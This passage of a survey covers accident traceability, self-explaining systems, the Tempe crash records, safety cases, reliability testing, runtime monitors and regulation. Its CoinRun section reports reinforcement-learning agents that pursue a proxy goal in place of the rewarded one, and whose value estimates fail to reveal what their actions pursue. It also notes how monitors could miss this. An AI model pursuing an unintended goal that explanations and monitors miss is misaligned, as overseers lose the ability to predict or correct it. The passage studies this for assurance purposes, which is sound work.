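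A high completeness score can also be misleading. A supplier that required only links 4 and 5 could report a completeness of 1 for the same incident. Georgiades leaves the list of required links to future standards for each industry. Completeness also doesn't show that the records are true. If an installer had swapped two sensors' labels, all six links could be present and the trace would still lead to the wrong crossing. To find that error, someone would have to put a box under one sensor and check which label appears with the detection.

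His timing measures have similar gaps. One records a violation when a step has a later timestamp than the step that follows it, after allowing for clock error. Suppose a sensor's clock runs 3 seconds fast, and a reading waits 3 seconds in a buffer before the gateway receives it. The clock error cancels the delay, so the reading looks fresh and the measure records no violation.

Another measure is the age of the newest evidence behind an action. If the vehicle used a camera image 0.05 seconds old and a message 3 seconds old, the result is 0.05 seconds. The action would pass a 0.2-second limit even though the message was badly out of date. To catch stale messages, an operator would have to limit the age of each input separately.

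### Participation and causation

A trace shows which evidence was involved in an action, but not whether it caused the action. Georgiades gives the example of a valve that closes shortly before an incident. The trace leads back to three sensors, and engineers later find that one of them was faulty. The fault may have caused the valve to close, but the valve might have closed even if the sensor had been working.

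In the warehouse, the camera and the crossing sensor might both have contributed to the decision to continue. Engineers could test whether a false distance from the sensor mattered by giving the same version of the model the true distance and seeing whether the vehicle stops. This counterfactual test requires the exact inputs and model version, which a good trace identifies.

A trace can also miss a cause that no device transmitted. If one vehicle parks in front of another's camera, no message passes between them, so a graph built from messages has no arrow for the influence. Georgiades covers systems whose actions change their own later readings and requires their traces to continue from one cycle to the next, but designers can record such an influence only if they have thought of it.

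The paper (version 0.1.0, August 2026) reports no implementation or experiment, and no one else appears to have published an implementation yet. Georgiades describes "IoXT Certified" as a possible future label that would require independent testing, and warns companies not to award it to themselves.

### Systems that explain themselves

Traces preserve evidence for someone else to interpret, but researchers who study self-explaining systems want the system to interpret it. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, define self-explainability as a system's ability to generate and output explanations of its behaviour while running. They require an explanation to include the behaviour, the important factors behind it and at least one reason. They exclude systems that only keep logs, because readers have to work out the reasons themselves.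 They also exclude tools that only rank inputs by importance, such as SHAP.

Suppose a smart home has one rule that opens a window when the room is warmer than 24 °C and another that turns the heating off when a window is open. A log might record a temperature of 24.3 °C and an open window at 15:02, then a heating shutdown at 15:03. A self-explaining system would combine these entries into an explanation: "The heating is off because the window is open, and the window opened because the room reached 24.3 °C." Even with rules this simple, the explanation helps a resident who knows only the heating rule and so can't tell why the window opened. But if the thermometer is in direct sunlight, it may read higher than the room's temperature, and the explanation would miss this even though it is faithful to both rules.

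Self-adaptive systems are harder to explain because they change their own settings or rules while running. If the home has learned to open the window at 22 °C in summer, an explanation of a July event has to use the rule that applied then. A system can be self-adaptive, self-explaining or both.

Beyer and colleagues describe several designs for explaining connected devices. In a smart-home design by Houze and colleagues, each explanatory component covers particular parts of the system, and a central component, Spotlight, combines their information into text. Burmeister and colleagues instead have experts write a description of each device, which a program merges into an account of the whole system. Burmeister's team planned explanations in ordinary language but had not implemented them. The MAB-EX framework monitors a system, analyses its behaviour, builds an explanation from a model of the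 system and presents it to a particular audience.

Jiang and colleagues designed a system for an aircraft assembly line. It identifies the inputs that most influenced its neural network, displays bottlenecks and writes a report with suggested improvements. A production manager could use the report without reading the network's weights. However, the explanation starts with the data that reach the network, so it might not reveal that a gateway had swapped the readings from two assembly stations.

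Few of these systems are close to everyday use. Of the 105 studies that Beyer and colleagues reviewed, 24 met their definition, and they classed 11 of those as concepts or theory. On their scale from 0 to 5, no system that researchers have built exceeds level 2, at which a system detects when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it without being asked. Level 3 systems, which adapt explanations to different audiences, exist only as proposals or partial prototypes. Researchers tested one of the driving systems in a simulator and another on a model car, so these results provide little evidence about explanations in live traffic.

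The review also found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanations. None of the 24 studies tested robustness, for example by checking whether an explanation stays the same when an input changes slightly. Robustness matters in a connected system, where a gateway might round a temperature or deliver it a moment late.

### The cost on small devices

Recording and explaining every action uses bandwidth, memory, storage and energy. Georgiades lists these costs as questions for research and gives no measurements.

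Suppose, for illustration, that each record takes 300 bytes, each decision needs six records, and each of forty vehicles makes ten decisions per second. Together the vehicles produce 0.72 megabytes per second, or about 21 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, which an ordinary server can easily store. The records would be a greater burden on a battery-powered sensor. If its reading takes 4 bytes, adding a 300-byte record means transmitting 76 times as much data.

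The proposal therefore allows small devices to send a hash, a summary or a reference to data stored elsewhere. A hash lets an investigator check whether anyone has altered a stored reading, but it can't restore a deleted one.

Explanations also take processing time. If the vehicle's computer needs 20 milliseconds to run the network once, and an approximate Shapley calculation requires 1,000 runs, one explanation takes 20 seconds, during which the vehicle makes 200 decisions. Saving the inputs and model version and calculating the explanation later on a larger computer would be more practical. That would suit an investigator, but not a worker who wants to know immediately why the vehicle is moving towards her.

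### What the records established in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, used the system's records to reconstruct the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Recorded classification | Predicted path or planned response |
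|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
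| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time but never classified her as one. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or assumed she would travel along the lane, although she was walking across it.

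Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact when the system first classified her as a bicycle. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in about 42 m within its own braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the collision if the brakes had responded without delay.

Once the system recognized the emergency, two other design choices affected what it did. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If a collision was unavoidable, the system was also not designed to brake as hard as it could just to reduce the severity. A saliency map might have helped explain why the classifier chose "bicycle", but it would not have revealed either of these rules or the discarded history.

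Investigators learned all this without a post-hoc explanation method, but they needed information about the system's design because a list of classifications doesn't show what the software does when a classification changes. The records also didn't show why the classifier changed its output so often. An engineer repairing the classifier would need to find out why, perhaps with the methods described earlier.

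Video from inside the car showed that the operator was looking down until about one second before the crash, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. An explanation that covered only the software would have left out the operator's inattention as a cause.

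According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a communication delay made it unclear whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. Under the completeness formula, the slowdown would probably count as an orphan action. This uncertainty hardly affected the investigation, though, because a gradual slowdown could have achieved very little in the last 0.2 seconds.

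### Records with several owners

Investigators of the Uber crash relied on Uber itself for the summary of the crash data and the playback they used. In the warehouse, investigators would need three companies to cooperate, and the gateway's supplier might refuse to release its software because it is a trade secret. A contract could require each supplier to provide timestamps, units and version numbers but not its code. For a counterfactual test, an independent examiner could run the vehicle's model on the manufacturer's premises.

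Updates make such tests harder. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. The company told the NTSB that this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging evidence about the new software, but Uber had made several changes at once, so the test doesn't show which of them would have prevented the crash. To test the effect of the discarded history alone, engineers would have to change that rule in the version running at the time, which the NTSB identified as 2018.071.3p1. They can do this only if the company has kept that version.

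Privacy is a reason to keep less data. Video of the operator was important evidence in Tempe, but similar cameras in a warehouse could let a manager time every worker's breaks. Georgiades calls for limits on how long companies keep records and who can see which parts. A company that deletes everything after a day protects its workers' privacy but can't trace the effects of a faulty sensor it discovers a week later. It could instead keep the small records of links for months and delete images after a day, unless an incident requires it to preserve them.

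The records also need protection from tampering, since a supplier or an attacker could change a timestamp to shift the blame. A digital signature can reveal changes made after a device signed the record, but not whether the original reading was false, because a hacked sensor can sign a false distance.

### Rules for data recorders

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Vehicles must record and store safety-relevant data from the driving system, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The data must also be available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

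GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, identifies the text as UN Regulation No. 185. The forum adopted the same rules under a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China, and GlobalAutoRegs lists them there as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. AFP quotes the secretary of the responsible UN working party, who expects January 2027, while UN News reports that they take effect about a month after adoption. The January date is probably more reliable because it comes from a named official.

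During drafting, the UN group on recorders agreed to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would have covered the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact in Tempe. The drafters changed the recording specifications again before adoption, so the final requirement may differ. Investigators would also need maintenance records, because even a 14-second recording would not show that an installer had swapped two sensors months earlier.

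Access to data is a separate question from recording it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, in May 2026, the group was planning guidance for July on what "readily accessible" data means and who can have access. Regulators are also considering changes to the event data recorders that many cars already carry. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a proposal to record more about collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A recorder triggered by a severe jolt or an airbag can miss such collisions, and in the Tempe collision the airbags did not deploy.

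Regulation No. 185 applies to road vehicles, so it would not require a recorder in the warehouse vehicle. Even in a car, a recorder can log when a message from a roadside sensor arrived, but it cannot log that the message had waited three seconds in a gateway unless the message still carries its original timestamp.

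## Whether explanations support a safety claim in deployment

Records show what a vehicle did in service. A manager deciding in advance whether forty vehicles may run overnight has only what engineers learned in trials, so her decision depends on the premise that those findings carry over to service. Distribution shift threatens that premise. It is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use, such as taller shelving or an updated gateway.

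### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and pits, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

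Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent only if doing so helps predict its behaviour, and they do not assume that the network represents the goal internally.

In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same event. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express the problem as follows:

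$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E} \qquad\qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

E is the set of training levels and E′ the set of new ones. R rewards the coin, R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end, and π with either superscript is the best policy for that reward. On the training levels, the agent's policy π matches both, so no amount of ordinary play there can show which goal it has learned. Only a change to the level can separate the possibilities:

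| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the goal is to move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin halfway along | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin halfway along, and a wall the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Runs through the wall |

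Before Koch and colleagues moved the coin, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already explained a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They traced how features in one layer of its network affected its value function, which estimates future reward. They found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws (a type of obstacle), and coins raised the estimate. They tested part of this account by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other causes hardly changed. However, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were invisible, so the account was incomplete and the network must also have detected buzzsaws in other ways. Still, most saliency maps have far less evidence behind them.

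A reader of the explanation could easily have concluded that this agent was heading for the coin. Koch's team later ran the published network on levels with moved coins, and the network ignored the coins there too, although those levels also looked slightly different from its training levels. The explanation may still have been right about training. A coin there reliably meant that the end was near, so seeing one would raise the agent's estimate of success whether it was heading for the coin or for the wall behind it.

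Koch and colleagues then examined their own agent's value estimates in 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent behaved as if its goal was to move right, although its value estimates fit a goal of reaching the wall. This kind of agent outputs its actions separately from its value estimates, so an explanation based on the estimates can identify a goal that the agent's actions don't follow.

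### Telling two goals apart

Performance scores can also be ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in much the same way, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is not clear evidence of partial success. In some runs, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

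Their own method used unlabelled images of the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, and a person then chose between two example pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent still collected only 71.70% of the coins. This result comes from a company testing its own proprietary algorithm. The method also needs images from the new conditions, which a warehouse may not have until its shelving has changed.

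Under a behavioural test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome only if it would act differently when that outcome was already guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent would still run to the right if it were guaranteed the coin, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places would act differently, so it passes the test.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored it less often as the percentage rose. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But the designers have to know which feature to vary. If every trolley in the warehouse trials stood on a yellow floor marking, for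 example, engineers would need to think of moving one off it.

An explanation of one network may not apply to its replacement after retraining. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links such preferences to the arbitrary colour channel through which an agent detects its goal, and suggests that the goal an agent learns can vary with the random seed used in training. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in Sokoban networks trained from different random starts.

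### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who want to rely on an explanation have to say what it is evidence for. They can do so in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Safety-case templates written for the UK's defence laboratory (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) divide the case into claims about the system, factual evidence, and arguments that use the evidence to justify the claims.

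For the warehouse, the main claim might be that a vehicle collides at most once per million crossings if it travels at no more than 2 m/s, the lights are on, and messages are no more than a fifth of a second old. Engineers would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the vehicle detects trolleys, brakes in time and rejects old messages, and support each with evidence such as test results or braking measurements. The conditions are part of the claim, so the case doesn't cover a vehicle running in the dark.

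Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend recording "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the vehicle hit a trolley. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. Suppose the engineers cite a saliency map that is bright on trolleys as evidence that the vehicle will stop for trolleys in a rearranged warehouse. The yellow marking under every trolley in the trials is an undercutting defeater. The vehicle may well stop for trolleys anywhere, but the map gives little reason to think so.

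AMLAS sets out how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, illustrated here with invented requirements for the warehouse vehicle:

| Stage | What developers establish | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the component must do to keep the whole system safe | Identify any object in a crossing from 8 m away |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Detect 99.9% of trolleys in all lighting used on site |
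| 3. Data | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Images from the vehicle's own camera height, by day and night |
| 4. Learning | A justified choice of model that passes internal tests | The best of several candidate networks |
| 5. Verification | Test results on data hidden from the developers, a proof, or both | Another team tests images taken through a dirty lens |
| 6. Deployment | Safe behaviour in the complete system, with checks on assumptions | The vehicle stops if the light falls below the tested level |

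Developers can go back to an earlier stage at any time. If verification shows that the network misses trolleys in bright sunlight, for example, they may need to collect more data.

### Where interpretability enters the standards

AMLAS mentions interpretability at three of these stages but doesn't require it by default. In stage 2, the safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness. Interpretability is a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but developers should make it a safety requirement only if they can link it clearly to a safety outcome. The safety argument template includes complete branches for performance and robustness, and leaves room for others such as interpretability.

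In stage 4, interpretability can influence the choice of model. The guidance gives the example of decision trees, which may suit some medical problems better than neural networks because clinicians can understand the basis for a decision. In stage 5, developers who have set an interpretability requirement may need to test with people whether the system meets it. In one example, a system produces a labelled map of a patient's retina as a step towards a diagnosis. Testers could show clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to check that the maps are clear enough to interpret. This would not test whether the maps remain reliable at a hospital with a different scanner.

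Hawkins and colleagues wrote their method mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, though they say it may also help with reinforcement learning. It therefore suits the warehouse vehicle's trolley detector better than a policy learned by trial and error, like the CoinRun agent's.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards outcome-based standards, which set high-level objectives without specifying exactly how to show that a system meets them. Under such a standard, a company may use explanations as evidence but can also argue its case in other ways. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument and treats explainability as one of several properties that can matter to safety.

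Aviation guidance gives explanation the largest role. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from aviation, rail and the car industry, lists explainability among seven main challenges for certification, alongside others such as robustness and data quality, but sets no rule for it. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets explicit explainability objectives, some for developers and investigators and others for the people who use a system in operation. But it covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later guidance.

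Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether a safety case can stay valid when the system keeps changing. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, they argue that traditional cases assume a fixed specification and known ways of failing. Developers of modern AI often discover what a model can do only after training it, and may have no agreed right answers to test it against. An outside supplier may also make updates to the model that the system owner doesn't control. The paper proposes reusable templates and a safety case that developers update with new test results and monitoring data.

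Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including "mechanistic" evidence about how a model works. They also write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms, which limits arguments that depend on understanding components. A company could therefore use mechanistic evidence for a small network but might have little of it for a large one. The paper's case study is a system that evaluates government tenders, so it doesn't show how well the templates would work for a moving machine.

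### Reliability without explanation

Most of these standards give interpretability a small role, which fits an argument from the philosophy of medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and that plausible theories about why a treatment works have often proved wrong. He concluded that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining its decisions. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argued that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justified confidence or detecting discrimination, and that other methods may serve that purpose as well or better.

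This is persuasive when a system works under stable conditions and people can test it often enough. The comparison with drugs is weaker for the warehouse vehicle, because its software is updated and its actions can change the conditions it or other vehicles meet later, whereas one patient's aspirin doesn't affect the next patient. London and Krishnan could fairly reply that updates are a reason for more testing, and that an update also makes earlier explanations out of date.

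Testing has a limit of its own, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose a vehicle fails at each crossing with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

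After 10,000 crossings without a collision, the engineers can claim only that the vehicle collides in fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 crossings. To claim a rate of one collision per million, they would need about 3 million crossings without a collision. Forty vehicles making 200 crossings a day each would take 375 days to complete that many.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher rate, they would have to drive without a death for:

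$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles, by the same kind of calculation. A large fleet can cover such distances much faster, but probably not with one unchanged version of its software.

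The bound also assumes that test conditions match conditions in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates reliability using an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose the vehicle fails once per million crossings in the open and once per thousand where shelving hides part of the view. If the view is partly hidden in 1% of crossings, the vehicle fails about 11 times per million overall. If taller shelves raise that share to 10%, it fails about 101 times per million, although the vehicle hasn't changed.

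When the shelves change, engineers who have tested the two kinds of crossing separately can recalculate the overall rate without explaining the network. But they have to know that half-hidden crossings matter. A profile of CoinRun's training levels, for example, would not have included a coin in the middle of a level.

### Explanations as a guide to testing

Defenders of explanation can reply that even a rough saliency map can save a great deal of testing by suggesting what to test. Suppose the vehicle fails to stop for a trolley half the time when the yellow floor marking is worn away, and that a trolley and a worn marking occur together at one crossing in 10,000. The failure rate is then 1 in 20,000, and engineers would need to test about 60,000 random crossings for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If a saliency map leads them to test with the marking covered and a trolley in the crossing,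 five trials give them a 97% chance. Even if the map suggested ten wrong causes before the right one, and they ran five trials for each cause, they would need only 55 trials.

However, such targeted tests can't replace random ones. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which is done to find faults, from assessment testing, which is done to estimate reliability. Fifty-five trials with covered markings and without a failure would make one fault unlikely, but they would provide very little evidence of how often the vehicle fails in normal use.

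Explanations could also reveal weaknesses that all forty vehicles share because they run the same policy. If one vehicle hits a trolley and engineers find that the policy depends on the marking, the operator can make every vehicle stop at crossings where the marking is worn before another one fails. Without knowing the cause, the operator must either halt the whole fleet or accept an unknown risk.

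Some evidence suggests that explanations help in this way. Beylier and colleagues correctly predicted from saliency maps which Atari agents would fail when the bricks changed colour. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent failed roughly 1 in 200 levels. They examined some of these failures with their method and could usually identify a cause, such as an enemy briefly hiding a buzzsaw. However, they chose the published examples by hand, and they were explaining failures that had already happened.

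*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports more mixed results from using saliency methods to find weaknesses in learned reward functions and predict their robustness. The methods revealed that the functions often relied on incidental features of the environment, but the methods also often highlighted irrelevant changes.

In CoinRun, it was moving the coin that exposed the agent's wrong goal. Hilton and colleagues did not try to predict what would happen when the coin was moved, so this isn't a fair test of their method, but it shows that a detailed explanation can leave a basic question unanswered. Neither they nor Beylier and colleagues compared their approach with other ways of choosing tests. A better experiment would give two teams the same agent and the same number of trials, give explanations to only one team, and count the planted faults each team finds.

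### Monitors, proofs and restricted conditions

Explanations also compete with safeguards that act while the vehicle is running or limit where it can go:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A possible cause to test | Several causes can coincide in every tested case |
| Random testing | A limit on the failure rate in the tested conditions | Rare failures and changed conditions |
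| Runtime monitor | That a stated condition holds now | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Formal verification | That a property holds for every input in a model | Anything the model omits or gets wrong |
| Restricted operation | That use stays within stated limits | Unknown differences within the limits, and lost working time |

A runtime monitor checks a system as it works. Bloomfield and colleagues describe separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind their safety case and to plan what happens if one fails. In its example, a car approved only for daylight measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. A driverless warehouse vehicle would have to stop instead.

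A monitor can also check statistically whether inputs resemble the training data, without explaining the network. Such a monitor might still have missed the problem in CoinRun, since the coin, walls and enemies all looked familiar and only the coin's position was new. A guard on the agent's behaviour could have flagged the agent for running past the coin, but only if someone had specified that it should stop there.

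Formal verification can cover every case within its assumptions, as it did for the small decision trees described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, whose steering advice was checked for consistency with a solver. Networks that process images are much harder to verify. They point out that proving a network's answer is stable when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives a user little information about how it will perform in rain. According to Dong and colleagues, solvers also scale poorly to large models and inputs, and a yes-or-no answer about the worst case is often less useful than an estimate of how often the network fails.

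Restricting a system to tested conditions is the most direct way to make trial results carry over, because it makes deployment more like the trials. A warehouse operator can fix shelf heights, repaint markings and require new tests before any update. A city can't control its streets to the same extent. Even in a warehouse, the restriction protects people only if it covers the features the policy depends on. Restricting the CoinRun agent to levels with the coin at the end would have worked, but nobody had a reason to write that rule before the experiment.

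Explanations can help most here by suggesting what to monitor or restrict. If tests confirm that the vehicle relies on the yellow marking, engineers can add a check for whether the marking is visible and use it until they retrain the policy.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must record events automatically, and its providers and users must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. It must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly, and come with instructions that describe its capabilities and limits. The people who oversee it must be able to understand those limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust.

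The Act doesn't require anyone to explain how a neural network computes its output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any system features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. People significantly affected by certain decisions have a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A worker might use this right if an organisation relied on a high-risk system to decide on her promotion. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act, such as employment and credit, so it would not entitle someone to an explanation of why a vehicle braked.

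A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. The duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law begin on 2 August 2028. Road vehicles mostly remain under their own approval rules, which are meant to take the Act's requirements into account.

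The new UN rules for driverless cars go beyond the data recorders described earlier. The text prepared for adoption relied on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Monitoring matters most for judging whether test results carry over to deployment, because it can reveal failures in conditions that the tests did not include.

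National rules also focus on results and responsibilities. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A 2021 German law requires a human technical supervisor who can deactivate a driverless vehicle remotely. Since 2021, the US federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A regulator can check all of these requirements without a faithful explanation of the vehicle's policy, although a company may need one to find out why its vehicles repeatedly crash.
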